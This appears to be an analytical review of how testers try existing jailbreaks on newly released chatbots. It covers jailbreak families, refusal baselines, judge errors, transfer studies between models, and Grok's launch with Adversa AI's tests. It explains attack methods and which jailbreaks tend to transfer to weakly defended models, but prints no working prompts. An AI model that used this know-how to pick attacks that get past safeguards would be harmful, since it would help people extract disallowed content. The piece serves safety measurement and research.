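# Existing jailbreaks on newly released chatbots, and what a promise of fewer refusals changes

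## How a new chatbot is tested with existing jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input written to make a chatbot answer a request its developer wants it to decline. Users have written and traded jailbreaks since chatbots became widely used in late 2022, and many outlast the product they first worked on. When a company launches a new chatbot, researchers, security firms and hobbyists try published or shared jailbreaks before they invent new ones. This is a kind of red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with or without its developer's consent.

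Some developers, most famously xAI with Grok, advertise chatbots that answer questions other chatbots decline. Launch tests of these chatbots are hard to interpret. When one gives a forbidden answer under a jailbreak, the jailbreak may have defeated a safeguard, or the chatbot might have answered without one. To tell which, a tester has to know which requests the chatbot normally refuses and measure how often it refuses them without a jailbreak.

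### Where refusals come from

A language model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse any request. In refusal training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it also declines requests similar to the training examples. They then put a system prompt before each user's conversation, with standing instructions that can rule out subjects or set a tone. Developers can change these instructions by editing the text, but they have to train the model further to change what it learned in refusal training.

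Other safeguards operate outside the model. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks the exchange and blocks content it classifies as harmful. Developers can apply one to the user's input, to the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, or to the answer itself. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, and stricter settings produce more of these false positives. A user who gets no answer often cannot tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible, and both cases count as refusals.

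The refusal policy, which sets out the requests the chatbot should decline, is a separate matter that people at the company decide. A company can allow crude jokes and explicit fiction while restricting questions about pathogens very tightly. Another can forbid a great deal in its policy but enforce little of it.

A chatbot can resist jailbreaks much better for some kinds of harm than for others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Davies (2025) said his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that unlock most requests in a category. Davies attributed the difference to companies' targeted spending on classifiers and extra training. More capable models resisted only slightly better. He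 admitted that hours of work are a rough measure, and his team had broken every model it tried. Still, a developer's safety document can report strong safeguards in the same week that users post toxic answers from the same chatbot, because the two concern different categories of request. Safeguards protect much less when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because users can then remove the safeguards.

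### The main kinds of jailbreak

In a role-play jailbreak, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules. Fictional or document framing places the request in a text where the forbidden material would look natural, such as a film script or case file. Encoding hides the wording, for instance in a cipher or a rarely spoken language, from safeguards that learned mostly from plain English. Gradual multi-turn escalation spreads the request over several messages that each look harmless. It is the largest group in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks. Machine-optimised strings are sequences of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that make a harmful answer more likely when added to a request. A program searches for these strings. According to *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the search takes far more computing than the other methods,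 and many versions need access to the model's internal values.

People mostly use methods that need no technical skill. In a red-teaming challenge that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed, 51.0% of the dialogues used impersonation or fiction. Encoding had the lowest success rate of any family of methods, at 9.4%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in automated tests on eight models. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, while encoding was among the weaker categories, which ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The low encoding figures don't necessarily reflect good safeguards, because a model that cannot decode a cipher also gives no harmful answer. A more capable successor might decode it and comply.

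### The launch test, step by step

The tester starts by choosing which existing jailbreaks to try. A jailbreak's published success rate is a poor guide to how well it will work on a new chatbot. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the rates in the original papers. They suspect that newer models resist attacks from several years ago and that attacks tuned to one model do not always work on others.

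Many shared jailbreaks address the old chatbot by name or mention its maker, so the tester then swaps in the new product's name and leaves the rest unchanged. Without this step, a jailbreak might fail for reasons unrelated to the new chatbot's safeguards.

Next the tester asks the chatbot a set of disallowed questions directly, each in a fresh conversation, and then asks the same questions inside the jailbreak. The settings and the number of tries should stay the same. A chatbot's responses normally vary somewhat at random, so a question that fails once may succeed later. If each independent try has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries.

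Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small older model from Meta. Asked once and directly, it answered none of them by the strictest of their scoring methods. Asked 100 times each, still with no jailbreak, it answered half. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, got a success rate of 83% from a version of the same model by repeating each of 160 direct questions 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set very high. An earlier study had reported 88% on that model for the best of 17 jailbreaks, also with about 50 tries each, but had tried the direct questions only once. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Even so, repeated asking may explain much of the success credited to the jailbreak.

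Finally, the tester scores the answers and compares the new chatbot with others on the same questions and jailbreaks. The security company Adversa AI did this with seven chatbots, including Grok.

### How the judge changes the result

A tester can read every answer when there are a few dozen, but usually has another program judge them when there are thousands. The choice of program can determine the result. The crudest programs search for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues used this method to score an attack that translates requests into rarely spoken languages, and got a success rate of 96.0%. When they had a language model grade how specific and convincing the answers were, the same attack got 2.7%. The phrase search had counted many failures as successes. In 31 of 50 answers that they read from one model, it had only translated the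 request back into English. They tested three small models and claim no statistical significance, but the difference between 144 and 4 successes out of 150 is too large to be explained by sampling error.

Even a sensible grading scheme needs a threshold for counting an attack as successful. StrongREJECT, the scheme that Nguyen and colleagues borrowed, gives a refusal 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for both specificity (s) and convincingness (c), and the final score is (s + c − 2) / 8, which ranges from 0 to 1. An answer rated 3 on both scales scores 0.5, which fails under their rule because they require more than 0.5, but would succeed with a cut-off of 0.25.

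Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six common judges against human labels. The best, JADES, wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one set of answers and 3.9% on a second, harder set. On the harder set, only 64.7% of the successes reported by the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite, matched the human labels. The researchers who developed JADES also created the first set, which may have raised its score there, but it also performed best on the second.

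Using the same judge for every chatbot does not guarantee comparable scores, because the judge can make different errors on each chatbot's answers. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case with two systems that both truly give harmful answers half the time. The judge is right on 80% of each system's answers, yet the first appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while the rates for the second are 90% and 30%. Something similar happened with Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which had an unusual way of answering safely that two judges in an earlier study often mistook for harm. A chatbot with a deliberately irreverent manner could plausibly have the same problem.

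### Baseline compliance and attack success rate

Once the judge and threshold are fixed, two fractions describe the test:

Baseline compliance = disallowed requests answered when asked directly ÷ all disallowed requests asked

Attack success rate = disallowed requests answered under the jailbreak ÷ all disallowed requests asked

The second minus the first is the jailbreak's effect, in percentage points. The models in the following table are invented.

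| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline compliance | 5% | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 45% | 60% |
| Effect of the jailbreak | 40 points | 20 points |

Chatbot B has the higher attack success rate, which is the number that matters for judging what an attacker can get out of it. But B already answered 40% of the requests without a jailbreak, and the jailbreak raised chatbot A's rate by twice as much as B's.

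B had fewer refusals to lose, so the drop can also be measured as a share of the refusals each started with. A still lost more by this measure, since the jailbreak cut its refusals from 95% to 55%, a loss of 42%, and B's from 60% to 40%, a loss of 33%. But if B's refusals had fallen to 25%, the two measures would disagree, because B would have lost fewer percentage points than A (35 against 40) but a larger share of its refusals (58% against 42%). When baselines are far apart, it is safest to report the rates both with and without the jailbreak so readers can calculate the change themselves.

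Baseline compliance also depends on whether the requests are actually disallowed. Chouldechova and colleagues reused 160 questions from an earlier study, in which asking directly had succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Many of the questions were innocuous, such as one about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They found that only one of ten questions on political activities had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A tester who uses a list like that on a permissive chatbot will record compliance that the developer intended.

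Testers can also use measures other than success rates. Davies counted hours, and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably.

### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members come from companies and universities, has a jailbreak benchmark that compares how safely a model answers with and without an attack. For version 0.5, Goel and colleagues put 1,200 questions in twelve categories of harm directly to each model and had a language model label every answer as safe or unsafe. A program then turned each question into several attack prompts, and the same language model labelled the new answers. The Resilience Gap is the share of safe answers to the direct questions minus the share of safe answers to the attack prompts, which equals the increase in the share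 of unsafe answers.

Across 39 open-weight models, which MLCommons did not name, the share of responses rated safe fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Every model did worse, and 35 dropped at least one step on a five-step grading scale, including six that dropped two. The size of the drop depends heavily on which attacks are included, because the benchmark weights them all equally even though the strongest had a large effect and the weakest had almost none.

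The judge is a weak point here too. On a separate set of 921 test items, it missed 17.1% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. That was the best balance among five candidate judges, one of which missed 84.8% of unsafe answers. The judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers to the benchmark's direct questions, because a 29.7% rate would have produced a baseline of at least 29.7% unsafe answers, and it reported about 20%. It probably erred less often on those answers than on answers to attack prompts, and if so, some of the gap between the baseline and attack results is judge error.

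In version 1.0, from October 2026, Maple and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Across eight open-weight models, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% when the models were asked directly to 18.65% under attack, or by 7.57 points. They warn against reading this as progress since version 0.5, because the models, questions, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in the new test had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old result. Three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked directly. They may have recognised the jailbreak and refused because of it, failed to understand the disguised request, or given harmful answers in a disguise that the judge could not read, but the data don't show which.

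Sexual content was the only category in which the overall rate of unsafe answers fell with jailbreaks, from 20.31% to 17.67%. Maple and colleagues point out that a high baseline leaves less room for a rise, but almost 80% of the answers to direct questions were safe, so there was plenty of room. With 24 direct questions and eight models, the drop is equivalent to about five direct answers and could easily be chance. The baseline also needs careful interpretation because MLCommons applies its own standard of harm to every model, regardless of what each developer permits. If a company chose to allow explicit fiction, those answers would count as unsafe even if its chatbot had followed the company's policy exactly.

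## The first transfer tests and what explains transfer

A jailbreak transfers when it was developed against one model and also works on another. By 2023, Google and Microsoft had released competitors to ChatGPT, and users had published dozens of jailbreaks for ChatGPT, so researchers could try the same prompts on several products and count how many still worked.

### A survey of four chatbots in 2023

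In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected 85 jailbreak prompts from a website and an earlier research paper. They tried the prompts on ChatGPT, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and on Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Most jailbreak research until then had targeted OpenAI's models. Some of the prompts mentioned ChatGPT or GPT by name, so the researchers replaced those words with the name of the chatbot they were testing.

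Before the jailbreak test, Deng and colleagues compared the companies' usage policies and asked five direct questions in each of ten restricted categories. The chatbots' behaviour did not always match the policies. OpenAI restricted political campaigning, for example, but its chatbots answered the campaigning questions. For the jailbreak test, the researchers kept four categories that every company both restricted and enforced, so the chatbots normally refused these questions when asked directly. They had also checked the policy for Ernie, a Chinese chatbot, but left Ernie out of the jailbreak test because few Chinese jailbreaks existed and it suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts.

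For each category, they put each of the five questions into each of the 85 prompts, repeated this ten times, and read the answers themselves. The table gives the number of successes in each category. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Chatbot | Adult content | Harmful or abusive content | Privacy | Illegal activity | Average rate as printed | Average rate out of 4,250 attempts |
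|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 400 | 243 | 423 | 370 | 21.12% | 8.45% |
| GPT-4 | 130 | 75 | 165 | 115 | 7.13% | 2.85% |
| Bard | 2 | 5 | 11 | 9 | 0.40% | 0.16% |
| Bing Chat | 7 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 0.63% | 0.25% |

The existing prompts drew 1,436 forbidden answers from GPT-3.5 and 27 from Bard. Deng and colleagues concluded that these prompts seemed to work only on ChatGPT, and they found none that worked consistently on Bard or Bing Chat. Even between OpenAI's own models, the number of successes fell by about two thirds, to 485 on GPT-4.

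The printed percentages don't fit the design that the researchers describe. Five questions, 85 prompts and ten rounds make 4,250 attempts for each chatbot in each category, but the rate printed for GPT-3.5 on adult content, 23.53% for 400 successes, implies only 1,700. The researchers may have counted four rounds instead of ten, or divided by the number of question and prompt combinations across all four categories, which is also 1,700. If they made 4,250 attempts, the printed success rates are two and a half times too high. The comparison between chatbots holds either way, because the same denominator applies to all four chatbots.

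The counts don't explain why Bard and Bing Chat resisted the jailbreaks so much better, but one likely reason is that the collection favoured prompts that had already worked on ChatGPT. People publish jailbreaks that worked for them, and most of those people had been trying ChatGPT. Swapping the product name in these prompts does not make them equally suited to another chatbot.

Another likely reason is filtering outside the model. Deng and colleagues timed the chatbots' replies and inferred that Bard and Bing Chat checked each answer for forbidden content while generating it, and cut it off if they found any. The companies had not disclosed their defences, so this remains an inference. If it is right, a jailbreak could have worked on the model inside Bard and still produced nothing for the user. Still, when the researchers trained a language model to write new jailbreaks, these succeeded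 in 14.51% of attempts on Bard and 13.63% on Bing Chat.

### Strings made on open models and tried on closed ones

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tested transfer with machine-optimised strings instead of human-written prompts. Their program used 25 harmful requests to search for strings that worked on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open-weight models. They then added the strings to 388 other requests and sent these to closed models, whose weights they could not inspect.

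| Target | Asked directly | String made on Vicuna | String made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These rates come from the paper's results table. Elsewhere, Zou and colleagues give slightly higher rates for GPT-3.5 (87.9%) and GPT-4 (53.6%).

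The last column counts a request as answered if any one of four strings worked, so it reflects an attacker who keeps trying. PaLM 2, a Google model, also had more chances to give a harmful answer than the others, because Zou and colleagues checked eight of its answers each time and counted a success if any was harmful. They set the GPT and Claude models to give one fixed answer. Most of the success is still clearly due to the strings, because the direct questions rarely worked. On GPT-4, where direct questions worked most often, the four strings together raised the rate by 38.9 percentage points.

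The choice of source models had a large effect, but its direction varied by target. Adding Guanaco to Vicuna raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. A longer combined string succeeded 79.6% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 24.2% on GPT-4. GPT-4's apparent resistance was partly confusion, because it often failed to understand the longer input and asked for clarification.

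Zou and colleagues suggest that their strings transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, but they have little evidence for this. In a separate comparison, strings made on Llama models trained on Claude's answers had the highest average success on closed models, but that average does not show whether Claude became easier to attack. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to make one model more like another and see whether transfer improves.

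### Jailbreak strength and similar representations

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran this test after a large survey of existing models. They used 20 open-weight models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion weights. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, for a total of more than two million answers.

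StrongREJECT, the grading scheme described earlier, gave each answer a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was. Angell and colleagues then calculated two numbers for each prompt on each model:

Jailbreak strength = average score of the ten answers

Jailbreak success = highest score among the ten answers

A prompt that gets one answer scored 0.9 and nine refusals has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9, because it can break the model but not reliably. The researchers measured strength on the source model and success on the target, and counted the target as jailbroken if its highest score was at least 0.5.

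They also needed a measure of how alike two models are. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called representations, as it processes it. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the representation of each one about four fifths of the way through the model's layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others whose representations were closest to it. Two models are similar by this measure if they place the same instructions near each other:

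Similarity = neighbour links found in both models ÷ neighbour links found in at least one

If two models have 50 of every instruction's 100 neighbours in common, the similarity is 50 out of 150 distinct neighbours, or 0.33. The instructions were all harmless so that the result would not depend on how the models refuse.

For each pair of models, the researchers then checked whether a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on the other (the target). They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target perfectly. They calculated the AUROC in both directions for each pair and averaged the two values.

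No pair of highly similar models had a low value. Values for dissimilar pairs varied a lot, and in some of those pairs strength still predicted success well. The relationship was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it grows stronger with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-weight Llamas, so similarity within that family may explain part of the difference.

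The AUROC also measures ranking, not how many prompts transfer. Suppose only the 50 strongest of the 10,329 prompts on the source work on a target. The AUROC would be a perfect 1 even though more than 99% of the prompts failed. A high value therefore means that an attacker can tell which jailbreaks are worth trying on another model, but not that most jailbreaks will work on it.

### What training on harmless answers adds

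Models with similar representations usually have similar histories. They may share training data, or the same company may have taught them to refuse in the same way, so the survey can't show that similar representations cause transfer. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity themselves by distillation, training one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher).

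They did this with three pairs of models from different families. Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on those answers. To stop the student from losing its safeguards, the researchers mixed in 5,120 refusals that the student had written before this training. The teacher never received a harmful request. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 when a Qwen model learned from a larger Gemma, and it rose by between 0.10 and 0.12 in the other two pairs. Distillation between models of the same family barely changed similarity.

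After distillation, the jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher than those that had been strong before, whatever cut-off the researchers used for "strong". This test used the same prompts and the same teacher before and after, so the improvement came entirely from a change in which prompts counted as strong on the student. The student had become a better guide to the teacher's weak points. The researchers also optimised new strings against each student before and after distillation, and the later strings transferred better in all three pairs.

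This is better evidence than the survey, although it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the representations. Similarity rose sharply near the start of training and then levelled off, but the transfer results didn't follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. It could also be that students pick up something else from their teachers that helps jailbreaks transfer.

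### The account that safety training fails to generalise

A more familiar explanation is that jailbreaks transfer because different developers leave the same things out of their refusal training. Developers can only include so many examples, so a model may learn to refuse a plain request but fail to recognise the same request inside a story, a cipher or a long conversation.

*SoK*, a review by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also tests 13 attacks. One of them, ActorBreaker, spreads a request over several turns. It succeeded 61.35% of the time on average across ten models from several companies, and its success was among the most evenly spread across the models. Xu and colleagues point out that most safety-training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges, which would leave many models with the same gap. They didn't train a model on longer conversations to see whether the gap closed. The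 attack also adapted to each model in this test, so the result shows that this kind of attack works widely but doesn't show that a finished prompt transfers.

Angell and colleagues argue that poor generalisation can't fully explain transfer. Their students trained on harmless answers from the teachers, which taught them nothing about which harmful requests to answer or refuse, yet jailbreaks transferred better afterwards. If transfer depended only on shared gaps in refusal training, the harmless answers should have made no difference.

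The argument is convincing against the strict version of the generalisation account, but the two explanations are compatible. A model has to recognise a disguised request as harmful before it can apply its refusal training, and that recognition depends on its representations. If two models represent the disguise similarly and neither was trained on anything like it, both may answer. Angell and colleagues say only that jailbreaks are "not merely" a failure of generalisation.

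### Attacks that fit one model too closely

Many jailbreaks don't transfer at all. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) think this happens because the search for an effective attack overfits the source model, exploiting peculiarities of its weights that other models lack.

Researchers estimated how much each part of a prompt influenced a model's reading of the user's intent by removing that part and measuring the change. In their example, a jailbreak string optimised on Llama 2 7B had 63% of the influence on that model but only 35% on the larger Llama 2 13B. The harmful words in the request therefore had more influence on the larger model, so it could refuse. Swapping the two halves of the string reduced its influence even on the original model, from 63% to 40%, which shows that the string depended on the exact order of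 its parts.

Zou and colleagues had noticed a similar problem in 2023. Success on closed models rose during the first half of their optimisation and then started to fall, even though the string's fit to the source models kept improving. Stopping early may produce a string that fits the source models less closely but works better on other models.

Lin and colleagues compared strings from Llama 2 7B with readable prompts that a second language model wrote and revised against that same model. The readable prompts succeeded on 56.2% to 85.6% of requests across six targets. The strings' success rates varied far more, from 1.4% on Llama 2 13B to 92.3% on Vicuna 13B and 96.1% on a Mistral model. This fits the overfitting account, since prompts in ordinary language should depend less on one model's exact weights.

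The success rates call for some caution, because Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On Llama 2 13B, the readable prompts had a success rate of 56.2%, but another language model rated the harmfulness of the answers at only 1.52 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The rates also depended heavily on the choice of requests. On GPT-4, the same kind of string succeeded for 27.2% of requests in one test set and 87.0% in another.

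The 1.4% figure also fits poorly with Angell and colleagues' explanation, because the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 are close relatives and one would expect them to have similar representations and good transfer. But neither was among the 20 models in their survey, so their similarity on that measure is unknown. A low success rate is also compatible with a high AUROC, as the 50-prompt example shows. And the survey used a fixed set of 33 methods, which is a different test from using a string that a program has fitted to one model. Similarity probably helps when a jailbreak exploits something the models share, and helps much less when the jailbreak depends on fine details of the source model.

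Another, simpler difference between the targets is that Llama 2 13B has strong safety training and Vicuna has much less, so almost any jailbreak may work on Vicuna.

### From strong models to weak ones and back

In *CCJA*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used several methods to make jailbreaks on open-weight models, then tested them on the other models. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had the strongest safety training in the study. When jailbreaks made on them were used on the weaker Mistral and Vicuna models, the success rate was at most 5% lower than for direct attacks. For jailbreaks made on the weaker models and used on the stronger ones, it was typically about 20% lower.

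The results for Zhou and colleagues' own method suggest that the second loss can be larger. Jailbreaks they made on Mistral succeeded 95.59% of the time on Mistral, 38.85% on Llama 2 and 47.29% on Llama 3. Attacks made directly on the two Llama models succeeded 67.17% and 80.68% of the time, about 28 and 33 percentage points higher. The 20% figure summarises several attack methods, which may account for the difference.

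Using more source models helped only a little. When Zhou and colleagues optimised their jailbreaks on Mistral, Vicuna and Llama 3 together, success on Llama 2 rose from 38.85% to 40.81%. They also added these jailbreaks to existing attacks on closed models, which raised one attack's success from 43.10% to 54.01% on GPT-4o and from 11.21% to 19.35% on Claude 3.5. Work on open models therefore helps against stronger closed ones, although most attempts on Claude still failed.

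Zhou and colleagues tested the first draft of each attack before optimising it, and the results help explain the asymmetry. The drafts already succeeded 85.6% of the time on the newer of their two Mistral models and 84.0% on the smaller Vicuna, compared with 15.6% on Llama 2 and 36.4% on Llama 3. A weakly defended model complies with a wide range of prompts, usually including the ones that defeat a strong model. A prompt that defeats the weak model may succeed only because that model is easy to break, so its success there is a poor sign of how it will do against a strong one.

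These rates come from searching the responses for refusal phrases, and they don't subtract requests the models would have answered without a jailbreak. If Mistral and Vicuna answered more of the requests when asked directly, some of the apparent transfer to them was baseline compliance. The models were also small, open-weight ones with at most 13 billion parameters, so the gap may differ for commercial chatbots with filters.

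### The transfer ratio

Xu and colleagues express transfer as a ratio:

Transfer ratio = attack success rate on the target ÷ attack success rate on the source

A ratio of 1 means that the jailbreak works equally often on both models, and a ratio above 1 means that it works more often on the target than on the model it was made for. Zhou and colleagues' jailbreaks had a ratio of about 0.41 from Mistral to Llama 2 (38.85 divided by 95.59).

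This can happen even when transferred jailbreaks succeed less often than direct attacks. Jailbreaks made on Llama 2 worked on that model 67.17% of the time, while direct attacks on Mistral and Vicuna succeeded more than 90% of the time. If the Llama 2 jailbreaks had success rates on Mistral and Vicuna within five percentage points of the direct attacks, as Zhou and colleagues' summary suggests, their transfer ratio was about 1.3 or higher.

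Xu and colleagues measured the ratio for 13 attacks, with four source models and three targets. Ten of the attacks had an average ratio below 1. CipherChat, an encoding attack, had the lowest, at 0.14, perhaps partly because some of the targets were small and may not have been able to read the cipher. The attack with the highest success rate on the targets, 43.42%, had a ratio of only 0.46 because it had worked so well on most of the sources.

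Three attacks had an average ratio above 1. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when the source has better safeguards than the target, since a prompt that fails on the source may still work on a weaker model. Zhou and colleagues found the same asymmetry, but the average ratios exaggerate it. The last column of this table instead shows the average success rate on the targets divided by the average rate on the four sources, taken from Xu and colleagues' main results.

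| Attack | Average success on targets | Average transfer ratio | Average target rate ÷ average source rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 28.37% | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 22.92% | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 11.42% | 2.62 | 0.44 |

The results differ so much because an average of ratios gives great weight to any source on which the attack rarely worked. DrAttack succeeded on 2.5% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49.5% of those to DeepSeek-V3. If prompts from both sources succeeded on 11.42% of requests to the targets, the ratios would be 4.6 for Claude and 0.2 for DeepSeek, averaging 2.4. The source rates in the transfer test may not exactly match those in the main results, so the last column is only approximate. Still, a ratio of 2.62 is easy to misread, because almost nine in ten transferred prompts failed.

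### What this means for a lightly defended newcomer

When a company launches a chatbot with weak safeguards, testers already have jailbreaks that other people refined against better-defended products. The difference in safeguards suggests that many of these jailbreaks will work with little or no change, so an attacker wouldn't have to discover anything new about the chatbot.

Being new does little by itself to protect a model from jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues report that the latest models are much more robust than older ones, and their 13 attacks succeeded against o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, only 16.8% of the time on average. But the attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time against Qwen3-235B, from 2025, slightly more often than against GPT-3.5, from 2023, at 59.2%. The amount of work a developer has put into safeguards seems to matter more than the model's release date.

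A new chatbot could also share some of an established chatbot's weaknesses if its developer trained it on that chatbot's answers, even if every answer was harmless. The evidence for this is indirect, because Angell and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer from the model trained on the answers (the student) to the model that supplied them (the teacher). Existing jailbreaks would have to transfer from teacher to student. A shared weakness should help jailbreaks transfer in both directions, but the student's own refusal training could still block jailbreaks that work on the teacher.

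Safeguards outside the model can completely change the result, as they may have for Bard. Angell and colleagues recommend separate classifiers because a classifier doesn't have to share the weaknesses of the model it protects. A developer can also block well-known jailbreaks specifically, in which case a good result against old prompts is little evidence of how the chatbot will handle new ones.

These findings don't imply that a chatbot with a permissive refusal policy is easy to jailbreak. The weak models in these studies had weak safety training. If a company allows more requests but defends its remaining restrictions well, the asymmetry is no reason to expect old jailbreaks to work unusually often on requests it still refuses.

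The transfer ratio can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out baseline compliance. Suppose an established chatbot answers none of a set of requests when asked directly and 20% under a jailbreak, while a newcomer answers 25% when asked directly and 35% under the same jailbreak. The jailbreak added 20 percentage points on the established chatbot and only 10 on the newcomer, but the transfer ratio is 35/20, or 1.75, which makes the newcomer look much more vulnerable.

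## Grok in 2023 and 2024: a promise to answer what others refuse

Elon Musk's company xAI announced its first chatbot, Grok, on 3 November 2023. According to xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), Grok had "a rebellious streak" and would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". In April 2024 the security company Adversa AI tried four jailbreaks on Grok and six competitors. Press coverage singled out Grok as the worst, but the published results are more ambiguous.

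### What xAI promised

In the launch post, xAI said it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". It listed adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to cause errors, as one of five research directions. It called Grok "a very early beta product" after two months of training, and gave access to only a limited number of users in the United States. The post compares Grok's scores with its rivals' on four standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming, but gives no figures on how often Grok refused requests or how well it resisted jailbreaks.

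xAI didn't define "spicy", which could cover anything from a rude joke to a drug recipe. It wrote that it wanted to empower users "subject to the law", but plenty of dangerous information is legal to publish. It also didn't say which questions the other systems rejected. When Pringle (2023), in *Meet Grok*, reported the promise for Fortune, she set it against ChatGPT's own account of what it would not answer, which included questions about political bias, propaganda and conspiracy theories. A chatbot's description of its own rules is weak evidence of what it does. Deng and colleagues had already found OpenAI's chatbots answering campaign questions that the company's policy restricted.

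The best-known example of Grok's openness came the day after the announcement, when Musk posted a screenshot of a user asking it how to make cocaine. Grok refused with a joke, advising the user to get a chemistry degree and a government licence, and added that making the drug was something it would "never encourage". Business Insider's *From cocaine-recipe requests to 'a never-ending orgy,' here's how things are going* (2023) recounts that Musk then posted a more detailed recipe, and it is unclear whether Grok wrote it.

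Musk also described a limit. *Elon Musk begins testing on a snarky AI bot named Grok* (McClure, 2023) quotes him as saying that Grok, "if pushed", would tell a user "what is available on the Internet via reasonable browser search". This is the closest thing to a refusal policy in the launch material, but it would be hard to apply because a model can't easily judge how much of an answer a reasonable search would turn up. Such a search can also turn up a good deal about drugs and explosives.

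The words "if pushed" also make Grok harder to test, because they imply that it might first decline a question and then answer it when the user insists. If a search would find the answer, Musk's standard allows it, and the user hasn't jailbroken anything. The same exchange on a chatbot with a stricter policy would count as a successful attack.

Some journalists took the promise to be mainly about politics. The Week's *How Grok, Elon Musk's 'rebellious' AI bot, differs from the others* cites a suggestion from Axios that customers might choose a chatbot partly because they like the politics of its answers. On that reading, xAI had not promised answers about weapons or drugs, so a tester who got bomb instructions out of Grok would have found a failed safeguard.

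Grok's behaviour didn't settle the matter either. The Daily Dot reported that when xAI opened it to more users in December 2023, one of them asked for help modifying malware, and Grok refused, saying the request went against OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's answers and that xAI had accidentally picked some up in Grok's training data. He called the problem very rare in a statement that The Hindu also carried.

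If Babuschkin was right, xAI had not chosen that refusal, and on this request Grok was as strict as ChatGPT, which it was supposed to be an alternative to. Angell and colleagues' distillation experiments suggest that training on another chatbot's answers might also pass on some of its weaknesses. But some ChatGPT text scattered through a large collection of web pages is a much weaker reason to expect ChatGPT's jailbreaks to work on Grok than deliberate training on ChatGPT's answers would be.

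### Adversa AI's comparison of seven chatbots

Adversa AI's *LLM Red Teaming*, from 2 April 2024, compares Grok with OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Bing and Mistral AI's Le Chat. The testers wanted to demonstrate how to test for a known weakness, not to find new ones, so they used one jailbreak from each of three broad families and a fourth that combined methods.

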